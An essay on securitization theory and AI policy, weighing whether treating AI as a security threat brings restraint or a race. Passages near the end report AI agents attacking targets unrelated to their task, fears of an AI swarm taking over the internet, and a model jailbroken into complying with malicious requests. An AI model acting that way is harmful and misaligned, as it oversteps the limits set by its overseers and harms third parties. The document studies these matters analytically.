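# Securitization of AI: Does Treating AI as a Security Threat Produce Restraint or a Race?

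## What it means to treat AI as a security issue

Securitization is the process by which an audience comes to see an issue as a threat to survival and therefore accepts measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The term comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, who developed the theory from the late 1980s. Their early cases were the Cold War in Europe, the environment and migration. Other researchers have since applied the theory to cyberattacks, climate change and artificial intelligence.

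American officials describe AI as a national security matter, and the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency have helped oversee it. Many organisations of scientists describe it as a danger to humankind. Both descriptions call for unusual action, though perhaps not the same action. Whether they lead states to limit the technology or to compete harder for it is disputed. The Copenhagen School's vocabulary is useful in this dispute mainly because it distinguishes three things that the word "security" can obscure: who is speaking, what they say is in danger, and what they say the danger is.

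### How an issue becomes a security issue

In the late Cold War, many writers wanted to widen "security" to cover pollution, poverty or refugees. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), objected that they assumed without examination that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. He proposed treating security as a speech act, an utterance that does something by being spoken, as a bet or a promise does. When a representative of the state calls a development a security matter, they claim a special right to use "whatever means are necessary" to block it. The danger may be real, but applying the label is still a choice with its own effects. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out that road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet only terrorism has been used to justify mass surveillance and the suspension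 of civil rights.

Wæver argues that the label carries such force because a security problem, in the classical sense, threatens to end the state as a sovereign unit. If that happens, no other question matters, so the security problem has to come first. He took the pattern from Clausewitz's account of war, in which each side's effort forces a greater effort from the other until the contest ends in victory or defeat. Wæver thought the same sequence of challenge, resistance and escalation could occur in non-military fields. His use of Clausewitz already contains much of the later suspicion that security language leads to races.

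*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) sets out the full scheme in five parts, which Critical Legal Thinking explains with page references. The *securitizing actor* makes the claim, and is usually a minister, a government or another influential elite. The *referent object* is whatever the actor says is in danger and has a legitimate claim to survive: a state, an economy, a national identity, a species. The *threat* is what the actor says endangers it. The *audience* is the people who must accept the claim, and the *extraordinary measures* are what their acceptance would license, such as secrecy, special powers or the use of force. E-International Relations' textbook introduction, *Securitisation Theory*, reduces most of this to three questions about any speech: security for whom, from what, and by whom?

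A claim that something threatens security is only a *securitizing move* until the audience accepts it, and such moves can fail. Wæver's example is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades the ruling parties had blocked change by calling it a threat to the system, a claim they could enforce with tanks if necessary. Then the claim stopped working, first within the elite, where nobody wanted to give the call to order. He adds that invoking security is always a risk, because a government that declares a fight for survival and gets no response loses more than it would in an ordinary political argument.

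Acceptance can also be partial. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review article, separates moral support from a formal mandate and cites Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair failed to persuade the public, but Parliament agreed, which was enough for him to act. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) mentions in passing that American officials have warned European governments that reliance on Chinese AI hardware is a security threat. It is not clear that European firms and officials accept the warning, since they have commercial ties to Chinese suppliers and often good experience with their products.

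It is hard to know whether an audience has accepted a securitizing move. Buzan and his co-authors require only enough "resonance" that emergency measures become possible to justify, a standard that *‘Securitization’ revisited* reasonably finds vague. A change of policy is one proposed sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, and a government may adopt an export rule or a subsidy for reasons that have little to do with fear. A president's speech about AI and national survival is therefore good evidence of a securitizing move but weak evidence of securitization. A law passed a year later is better evidence of securitization, though not proof.

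### One sentence, two threats

A politician might say today, "Advanced AI could destroy us, and the government must do whatever it takes to prevent that." This sentence has all the elements of a securitizing move, with a danger, a "we" and a demand for unusual powers. It leaves open who "we" are and what would destroy us.

Suppose first that the threat the speaker has in mind is a rival state that might build advanced AI before the speaker's own country does. The referent object is then the speaker's country, and the audience is the country's own president, legislature and voters, and perhaps some allies. It seems sensible for the government to fund data centres and military programmes, speed up permits, keep research secret, and stop the rival from buying the best chips. A rule that makes domestic developers wait six months for safety tests seems to help the rival. This is *national securitization*,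 in which the protected object is one state and the threat is usually another. It leads to what scholars of international politics call the security dilemma. The rival sees the spending and secrecy, cannot tell whether they are meant for defence or attack, and takes its own precautions, which leaves both sides less safe.

The speaker may instead mean the AI system itself, a machine that its makers cannot control. "Us" can then mean everyone. The obvious measures are limits on the training of the most powerful systems, licences, inspections, and a legal power to shut a system down. A system that escapes control in one country endangers the others too, so the government also needs foreign governments to adopt the same limits. The rival, which was the threat in the earlier reading, is now part of the audience, because the limits are of little use unless it accepts them.

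The two blanks in the sentence can be filled independently of each other. For example, a government might fear that a system built by one of its own companies could bring down the national power grid. The threat is then the technology, while the referent object is still one state. The obvious measures are domestic safeguards, which do not require agreement with other states.

The idea that the choice of threat shapes the remedy is an inference from the theory, but American writing about AI offers some evidence for it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) coded twenty-five texts from US government bodies, scientific and technical organisations and the press, and counted how often the codes occurred together. "Militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic", while "regulation" occurred with "catastrophic" 19 times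 and with "adversary" once. The corpus is small and hand-picked, and the counts measure words found near each other, not adopted policies. Still, the split is clear and runs in the direction one would expect from the two readings of the sentence.

They also found a split between speakers. The technical and scientific organisations mostly, though not always, described AI as a danger to humanity. Government bodies wrote about national security, some in terms of adversaries and some in terms of risks to manage. This split matters because, according to Wæver, only elites who speak from an official position can get an issue accepted as a security matter. In this corpus, at least, emergency powers belong to people who mostly speak for a country rather than to those who most often speak for humankind.

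One of the two readings also has an advantage because it fits the traditional idea of security better. Wæver argues that security developed as a field about contests between wills, in which one state tries to override the sovereignty of another. Environmental damage fits this idea badly because mostly nobody intends it. People who call it a security problem anyway tend to think in terms of threats, defences and the state, and to look for the danger abroad, which draws attention away from their own contribution. A rival state fits the idea exactly, while an AI accident fits it no better than pollution does. A system with goals of its own, if one existed, would fit rather well because it would be something like an opposing will. But even then, looking abroad would mislead, because the dangerous system might be in a data centre at home.

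### Security claims above the level of the state

The early theory dealt mostly with states and similar groups that treat each other as threats. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) explains that groups of this size easily cast each other as enemies, while a security claim made on behalf of the whole world struggles to find an audience. But it argues that the theory had underestimated the role of security claims above the level of the state. It uses the term *macrosecuritization* for a larger-scale security claim that groups many smaller ones under a single threat. During the Cold War, for example, a civil war in Africa and a strike in Italy had their own causes, but both came to be seen as part of one struggle. Climate change can have the same effect. *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet* (Kristensen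 and Mortensgaard) shows how the planetary threat shapes the way people see the ice sheet, which now appears as a danger to coastal towns thousands of miles away.

A macrosecuritization can protect something smaller than humankind. In the Cold War, the protected objects were two blocs and their ways of life, each threatened by the other. Presenting AI as the decisive contest between democracies and autocracies is a claim of the same type, and it points towards the same measures as national securitization, but with more allies. *Humanity securitization* is the narrower term for cases where the protected object is humankind and the threat is the technology or hazard itself. Writers on AI, including Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, often use "macrosecuritization" to mean only this form. The distinction matters because an argument that AI should rise above national politics could lead to a treaty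 between rivals or to a larger alliance against one of them.

National and humanity securitization coexist for AI in the United States, but they make conflicting demands on the same government. Humanity securitization also still faces the audience problem that Buzan and Wæver noted. Humanity has no parliament to grant a mandate, so anyone making a claim on its behalf has to persuade states one at a time, above all the strongest. The political scientist Nathan Sears later theorized that such claims fail because of rivalry between those strong states.

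### Moving out of emergency, or never entering it

Wæver, who invented the concept of securitization, argued for the reverse process, *desecuritization*, which moves an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary bargaining. His motto was "less security, more politics", and his model was European détente. West German governments of the time tried to stabilise the Eastern regimes to remove their excuse for treating every trade link or family visit as subversion. They hoped that matters the regimes had handled as threats would become challenges to be met by ordinary means. Wæver credits this policy with softening Eastern societies before 1989, though he does not claim that it caused the regimes' collapse. Critics reply that some problems warrant emergency treatment. They usually mean climate change, but people who expect catastrophe from AI can make the same argument.

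People can also take a danger seriously without declaring an emergency. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, distinguishes threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. People defend against a threat such as an army at the border, but they manage a risk such as houses on a flood plain by changing the building code and revising it for decades. Corry calls the speech act that turns an issue into a question of risk *riskification*, and insists that it is separate from securitization, with its own advantages and dangers. A plainer name is *risk framing*, which means treating an issue as a set of possible harms to manage through precaution and regulation, without an enemy or an emergency.

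Suppose a new AI model is good at breaking into computer networks. Officials who think in terms of threats will ask who might use it against the country, and will favour classified work, special powers and speed. Officials who think in terms of risk will ask what makes a break-in possible, and will want tests before release, incident reports and a margin of safety. Officials who treat the model as a matter of ordinary politics will weigh its dangers against its uses, as legislators do with cars. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, using a similar three-way scheme from other researchers, found all three approaches in Washington. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused heavily on risk and regulation. A 2024 State Department statement mentioned no threat, no adversary and nothing in need of protection.

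Real documents, however, usually mix the language of risk and security. Biden's order named national security among the things at stake, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count it as "risk-based securitization", a label that Corry's argument rules out. Corry's usage is clearer here, because if every mention of risk counted as securitization, a safety test and a secret weapons programme would both be results of securitization, and we couldn't tell what security language leads to.

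### Do the words do the work?

For most of the theory's history, scholars have disagreed about where the power of a security claim comes from. Some hold that an official makes something a security issue simply by calling it one. Others hold that the claim's power depends on the audience and the context. Thierry Balzacq, who addressed both in a 2005 article, is the best-known critic in this second group. *‘Securitization’ revisited* quotes his later definition, in which a securitizing actor uses metaphors, images, analogies and emotions, adapted to the circumstances, to convince an audience that it is vulnerable.

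The founding texts support both readings of how an issue becomes a security problem. Wæver wrote in 1995 that something is a security problem when elites declare it so. Three years later, he and his co-authors wrote that an issue becomes one only when the audience agrees. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, argues that the framework focuses too narrowly on dominant speakers and the single moment when they intervene. He thinks the school will have to give up some of one reading to keep the other. Stritzel (2007) objects that researchers have applied the theory to cases in contradictory ways. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, still divides the field into a "philosophical" and a "sociological" camp. He prefers the philosophical reading, partly because it preserves the responsibility of those who choose to speak of security.

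If the power lies in the words, then people who warned that AI could end humanity share responsibility for what governments did next, and different words might have led to a different outcome. If it lies in the setting, the same warning could produce a treaty in a decade of easy relations and a crash programme in a decade of hostile ones, and the speaker has much less control over which. The second view seems closer to the truth in the cases above. Blair used the same words with the public and Parliament, and the East European formula was the same in 1989 as it had been for years. But setting and audience are also the least developed parts of the theory. A contributor to a forum on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argued that securitization describes a process and falls well short of a full causal theory. It can be used to identify an accepted claim about AI, but predicting what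 the state will do after accepting one also requires history and the study of incentives.

### Four outcomes

The same AI security measure can count as both restraint and racing, so it helps to ask whom it slows. The best-known such measure, a government ban on selling advanced chips to a rival, restrains only the rival. The government's own developers can go on as fast as before, or faster. An observer who classifies the ban as arms control will conclude that security language brings restraint, while one who classifies it as competition will conclude the opposite.

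| Outcome | The state's own developers or forces | The rival's | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual restraint | Limited | Limited, under the same agreement | A treaty that caps the size of training runs |
| Unilateral safeguards | Limited | No matching commitment | A national law that requires safety tests before release |
| Denial | No new limits | Slowed from outside | Export controls on chips |
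| Racing | Faster, or with looser safeguards | No agreed limits | A government drops its testing rules for fear of falling behind |

*Mutual restraint* means limits that rival states accept together on developing, holding or using a technology. It is the hardest of the four to reach because it usually needs *verification*, a way for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement. *Unilateral safeguards* are limits that a state places on itself without a matching commitment from the rival. *Denial* means slowing a rival without slowing oneself. *Racing* means speeding up development or loosening safeguards for fear that a rival will get ahead. Fast progress alone does not show that two states are racing, because companies also hurry to beat other companies, and would probably do so even if no foreign power had AI.

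The outcomes can also occur together. A government may deny chips to a rival and race at the same time, or it may deny them and use the months it gains to work on safeguards at home. Denial may also push the rival to race if it takes the ban as proof of hostile intent. Max describes export controls, limits on investment and visa rules as strategic logic that governments impose on commerce from above. Such measures are a good sign that an audience has accepted national securitization, but we can infer little from them about whether anyone will build AI more carefully.

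There are five main views on treating AI as a security issue. Some people think security language leads to racing, because the audiences with the power to act are national, and they most readily believe in the threat of a rival state. Others agree but support racing, because they think a hostile state winning would be the greater danger. A more hopeful group thinks fear of AI could lead enemies to limit it together, as fear of certain weapons has before. A fourth group would keep AI out of security politics and regulate it like other hazardous technologies, partly because emergency powers are hard to reconcile with democratic control. Finally, some doubt that the language matters much, because they think states race or hold back according to what they stand to gain.

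## The case that security language leads states to race

The most developed version of this case is political scientist Nathan Sears's 2023 doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. Sears examines why states so often do too little about dangers that could kill everyone. He had already suggested in *Existential Security* (2020) that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse, and in the dissertation he tries to explain how.

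### Why the great powers decide

Sears starts from the audience problem that Buzan and Wæver noted. No world body acts for humankind, so a warning that a technology threatens everyone is in practice a request to the great powers. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, recounts that Sears once asked which states could physically destroy humanity and named the United States, Russia and China. If that is what defines a great power, the warning's audience is those three governments.

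Those governments also hear the national version of the warning, and they cannot easily act on both. With the atomic bomb, for example, the threat to humanity was a reason to open laboratories to inspectors, while the threat to the nation was a reason to keep them closed. Sears argues that great powers have room to agree on extraordinary measures when humanity securitization prevails among them, but that each puts its own power ahead of everyone's survival when national securitization prevails. The national version tends to prevail when leaders fear the rival more than the hazard.

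That last step is nearly a truism, since a government will naturally deal first with whatever it fears most. The theory has to explain what makes one fear larger than the other, and Sears offers three variables.

One factor is how stable the distribution of power among states is. A government that expects to be about as strong in ten years as it is today loses little by accepting a limit, but one that expects to fall behind, or has just pulled ahead, has more at stake. AI gives governments little reason to expect stability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. They add that AI that helps build better AI could give one state a decisive lead very quickly. Leaders who believe this have reason to feel insecure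 even when nothing has changed.

Domestic politics also matters. Sears looks at which groups have power over the people whose acceptance counts, and what those groups want. Most of the physicists who campaigned for international control of atomic energy began after the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, had ended. By then they had lost much of their access to government, and people who saw the bomb as a national asset outmanoeuvred them. The scientific organisations that warn about AI on humanity's behalf may be in a similar position, since they have no army or public budget to commit.

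The remaining variable is what leaders believe about the threat. Rendall develops Sears's argument in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which he summarises in a post, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. In his account, Harry Truman was only half persuaded by the calls for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Leaders' beliefs plausibly matter, but they are hard to use for prediction because we usually learn about them long after the leaders acted.

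### What the ten cases can support

Sears studied three attempts at humanity securitization in detail: the campaign for international control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the making of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and warnings about AI since 2014. He also reviewed a longer list of ten. The record is more mixed than the word "failure" in his title suggests, since he treats four of the ten as full or partial successes: the ozone hole, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, and nuclear winter (the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war). The other six are international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI.

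The successes help Sears's theory, because explaining why such claims fail requires comparing them with claims that succeeded. They also mean that his work does not support the view that claims on behalf of humanity are hopeless.

The list is weaker evidence that security language makes states *race*. Sears set out to explain why states fail to protect humankind, and a state can fail to do that without racing anyone. For example, governments mostly declined to pay what it would have cost to stop climate change and the loss of species. Atomic energy is the clearest case on the list of a failed appeal followed by a race. AI may turn out to be another, but people can't use it as evidence for a theory and then use that theory to predict what will happen with AI.

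The ten cases also cover only six hazards, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The outcomes within each of these groups probably influenced one another. Sears alone chose the cases and decided which had succeeded, and other scholars would decide differently. Belfield, who admired the work, doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated on it and launched the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also thought Sears could have included limits on anti-ballistic missiles as an excellent example of great powers agreeing.

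Adding one case and reclassifying another hardly changes the overall score. But the Convention matters more than the other cases because it is the only success among the three that Sears studied closely. If it was really a failure, the detailed part of the dissertation has no success to compare with the failures. A defender could reply that the theory is about getting the great powers to agree, which the Convention did, and that Soviet cheating is a separate problem of enforcement. That seems fair, but it means that winning the argument over language does not guarantee restraint.

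Another difficulty is that Sears includes the bad outcome in his definition of failure. Macrosecuritization fails, he says, when a credible actor presents something as a threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger. Failure therefore leaves humanity in danger by definition, which does not explain what caused the failure. A researcher who already knows that states failed to act can also nearly always find national security talk in the record and conclude that it prevailed. A better test would be to classify what leaders said before looking at what they did, and to look for cases in which national security talk dominated and states limited the technology anyway.

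Other scholars explain the nuclear failure with less emphasis on the contest between two kinds of security claim. Rendall argues that when scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity, and that by the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built so much around the weapons that getting rid of them was costly and difficult. He also argues that nuclear deterrence is tempting because it seems to make major wars rarer, even though it eventually leads to a far worse one. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to later ones. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that policymakers in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, or roughly, come to see them as permanent. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) proposes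 that the routines of deterrence give states a stable sense of who they are, so they cling to these routines even while admitting the danger.

These explanations are compatible with Sears's, and fear of a rival probably plays some part in all of them. But Rendall's applies even if nobody uses the language of national security, and he thinks it may extend to AI. He borrows an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers who expect advanced AI to kill everyone. AI companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, the top rung kills everybody, and nobody knows which rung is the top. An actor that cares mainly about the near future may always want to climb one more rung. If this is the main driver of AI development, better language would do little to slow it.

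### From the theory to one essay about AI

In 2024, Gideon Futerman, a researcher on existential risk, applied Sears's theory to *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must reach superintelligence before China. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity," and in his reading none of the six convincingly presents humanity as what needs protection. Of the essay's seven uses of "existential," three refer to an "existential race" with China, and only one refers unambiguously to the risk that AI itself poses to humankind. The referent object is therefore the United States, or sometimes the free world, and the threat is a rival state.

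The counts show what kind of securitizing move the essay makes, but not whether anyone accepted it. Futerman argues that expert communities have shaped security claims before, such as those about the ozone layer and nuclear winter, and that people concerned with AI safety already hold influential posts. But he also notes that an article in *The Economist* about "situational awareness" did not name Aschenbrenner. Rendall and colleagues note that later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. An official body was then making much the same move, but this does not show that the essay persuaded the commission, and the recommendation was not itself policy.

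Futerman's main charge is that the essay is performative, in that it makes a race between states more likely by presenting the race as a fact that sensible people must face. Once a government believes that national survival depends on being first, it will hurry whether or not anyone is close behind. He cites the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that many Americans believed in during the Cold War but that did not exist, and the Manhattan Project, which continued after the German bomb project had failed. Rendall and colleagues believe that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race would for now resemble these two cases, but it could also provoke China into racing.

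Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a lead so that it can spend some months on safety when the most dangerous systems arrive. Futerman's second argument is that a government would need to treat AI as a matter of national survival to get that lead, and would then have to stop treating it that way to use the lead for safety. By that point, the government would have a secret programme whose leaders measured success by their lead over the rival, and the scientists most worried about safety might have lost their influence.

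This may be the strongest argument that security language leads to racing, since it holds even if the lead is real and the people in charge sincerely intend to slow down. But it rests on few examples, and it shows only that slowing down would be difficult, not that it wouldn't happen. A leader who feared the technology enough could presumably order a halt, and a centralised programme might even make the order easier to carry out.

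Futerman's essay called national securitization "definitionally" dangerous because it leads to macrosecuritization failure. One reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman admitted that he had put the point badly, called Sears's definition slippery, and said he could think of scenarios in which macrosecuritization fails but states still act effectively. His argument therefore depends on the historical cases and the mechanisms he describes.

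The same reader did not understand why Futerman thought humanity securitization was feasible for AI, though the essay gives some reasons. AI companies have publicly acknowledged that their products might endanger humanity, which makes the danger harder for them to deny than climate change was for the oil industry. Halting the most advanced AI development would burden far fewer people than deep cuts in emissions. And superintelligence does not exist yet, so neither side would have to give up a weapon it already has. The United States would have had to give up its atomic bombs under the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy.

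These reasons suggest that AI might be an easier case than climate change or the early bomb. They do not show that Washington and Beijing would agree, and Sears's variables give little reason to expect it, since the balance of power is uncertain and the people who warn on humanity's behalf mostly lack official power. The theory therefore supports Futerman's diagnosis better than his hope. Someone who accepts all of it could reasonably conclude that national securitization will win regardless, and that working with national security officials is better than being absent when they decide. One reader asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor humanity securitization was likely. Futerman answered that AI policy already had tools, such as evaluations and technical standards, that work without declaring an emergency, and that national securitization would put them at risk too.

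### How the language reaches the rules

A race between states can show up in safety rules that governments repeal or never write, as well as in budgets and secret programmes. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh connected such rules with race rhetoric early on, in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They warned that either a race or the story of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or increase the risk of conflict. This was largely a forecast at the time, and two papers from 2025 look at what has happened since.

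In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) says that policymakers have increasingly accepted what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" since 2022. This is the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. In ordinary politics, a legislature can weigh a testing rule against its costs and settle on a milder version. Legislators who believe that each month of delay threatens the nation's survival have little to weigh, and anyone who proposes the rule may seem to be helping the enemy. Rivals who reason this way all remove their safeguards and become more exposed to dangers that cross borders. Abiri adds that the same logic reduces international coordination to declarations of principle.

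He then argues that the belief depends on three assumptions, which are that speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that a country that leads without safeguards is safer than one that keeps them. He rejects all three. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure dates from early 2025, and the gap could widen again, but it is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months can make a country permanently safe. Against the second, he relies partly on research about environmental rules, whose findings may not apply to AI.

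His best-known example is a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation. Its supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the AI race to China. The House passed it in May 2025, but it did not become law. By the Copenhagen School's test, this was a securitizing move that persuaded one audience but not another.

Abiri also says that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it serves powerful interests, above all companies that would rather not be regulated. This is probably true, but it makes the effect of security language harder to isolate. A company that dislikes a safety law will look for a respectable argument against it, and if it could not mention China it might talk about jobs or innovation. Better evidence that security language made the difference would be legislators who supported a rule until someone described it as a gift to a rival.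 Abiri himself accepts that AI raises national security problems and argues that they require stronger regulation, for instance against cyberattacks and biological weapons. That is a national security argument for unilateral safeguards, so the danger seems to come mainly from defining the threat as a rival state that might get ahead.

Engineers who build a reactor or a weapons system work to a risk threshold, a level of danger above which they must act and below which they may accept the risk. No legislature or international body has set such a threshold for AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and organisations concerned with "AI safety" have set their own, and have used the supposed race with China to justify accepting more risk in military systems than older standards would allow. People still use terms such as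 "safety case" and "red-teaming", but the practices they describe are now much less demanding. This can happen without any change in the law, so a study that only counted legislation could easily miss it.

They argue that talk of existential risk, like talk of an arms race, lets technologists direct attention to speculative dangers while unreliable systems enter defence and critical infrastructure. If they are right, replacing talk of an arms race with talk of a threat to humanity would not be enough to protect safety standards. But their evidence that the vocabulary changed is stronger than their evidence about motive, and many people who fear human extinction from AI want slower deployment, including by armed forces.

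Their most interesting evidence comes from the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, helped found modern risk analysis while the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union. He thought Truman had been right to use the bomb. Yet for nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks people accept in everyday life, and a design target far below that. He also held that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept.

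Khlaaf and Myers West use this history to criticise today's AI companies, but it also counts against any general claim that security language prevents restraint. Americans believed they were in a struggle for survival, yet they set strict limits on at least this part of nuclear technology. Regulators and elected representatives helped set those limits, whereas the companies now proposing thresholds for AI often sell the systems themselves.

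## The case that winning the race is the safer course

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay Futerman criticised, agrees that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous. But he thinks losing it would be worse, and that only a country well ahead of its rivals can be careful. Versions of this view are common in Washington and at AI companies, though its supporters disagree about how a lead should be used.

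### Why stopping looks more dangerous

Aschenbrenner started from the claim that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the part of *Situational Awareness* about China, he granted that Chinese models in 2024 were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies. But he expected the Chinese government to make an extraordinary effort once it saw AI writing software and earning large sums, whether or not Americans talked about a race. He thought China could catch up by building faster, since it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. It could also steal algorithms from American companies with poor security.

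China is certainly a rival, but it may not be racing to superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025), China accepts a lag of a year or two in models, copies what it can, and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, drones and missiles. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also warns in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It expects a continuing contest for advantage.

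Aschenbrenner does expect something like a finish line, because he thinks advanced AI could give whoever has it first a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours with 292 dead, against tens of thousands of Iraqis. He reasons that if AI can do the work of billions of scientists, it could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A country one to three years behind in AI would then be decades behind in weapons. He thinks such a lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence, by finding hidden submarines, for instance.

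This premise is very speculative. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, replies that no single threshold in AI confers a decisive advantage, and that armies benefit from systems they can test and field, which may not be the newest. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Anthropic gives a more modest and believable example. Its Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. That advantage is worth having, but it is temporary and would not justify the risks that people might accept to avoid permanent defeat.

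Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a treaty instead of a race "fanciful". He argues that the nuclear cuts of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a government that secretly built a few more would have gained little. If two countries both stopped short of superintelligence, a small secret programme could upset the balance of power, as it could between two countries with no warheads. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, had similar doubts. Its final report of 2021 opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because nobody could verify compliance, and urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. The commission reached these conclusions without assuming that superintelligence was near.

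If governments can't rely on a rival's promise to stop, they need a lead to have time for safety. Aschenbrenner expects that with a lead of only two months, the United States would rush through the most dangerous stage of development. With a two-year lead, it could use part of that time for safety, perhaps by delaying for six months to get better assurance that its systems were safe, or by moving much of its computing power to safety research. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer not to interfere with China and to share the benefits in exchange for limits on proliferation.

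### Leading to win and leading to slow down

Some people want the lead simply to win. President Trump wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing regulations into law would lose the race and threaten every American. They see safety rules mainly as an obstacle, since each month of delay shrinks the lead.

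Others want the lead so that they can slow down safely. They also want to deny China chips, but would use the time gained for safeguards at home. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). In 2023, he had thought that slowing AI made little sense, since researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

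Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one possible limit, under which a model that reached a set capability level would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing further. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk.

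Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", so that they have room to go slowly. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* lists some of his proposed measures: no sales of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling, and action against unauthorised *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims conflict only if China's speed stays the same, and Amodei hopes to reduce it. But Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he also acknowledges that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow.

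Whichever purpose it serves, a lead is worth little if the leader can't control what it builds. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese, which assumes that American killer robots would obey Americans. Bauschard questions that assumption for an AI powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of national strength. *Against Racing to AGI*, a paper on the self-interest of states, argues that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe and make safety research less likely to work.

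People who want a lead in order to slow down reply that control depends on care, and that American companies are more careful. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites tests by a US government centre in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These differences are serious, but the swarm that alarmed Amodei was American, and the differences mostly concern whether users can misuse a model rather than whether its makers can control it.

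### How large is the lead?

Recent estimates of the American lead run from two months to about two years. Trump gave one of the highest after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, saying the lead was at least a year, maybe a year and a half, and that some people said two (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Most of the other figures are lower. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript, compares scores on dozens of tests and finds a lag of about six and a half months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of seven months from the research group Epoch AI. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

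| Date | Source | American lead | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Astral Codex Ten | 1–2 years | Tenfold advantage in computing power, converted into time |
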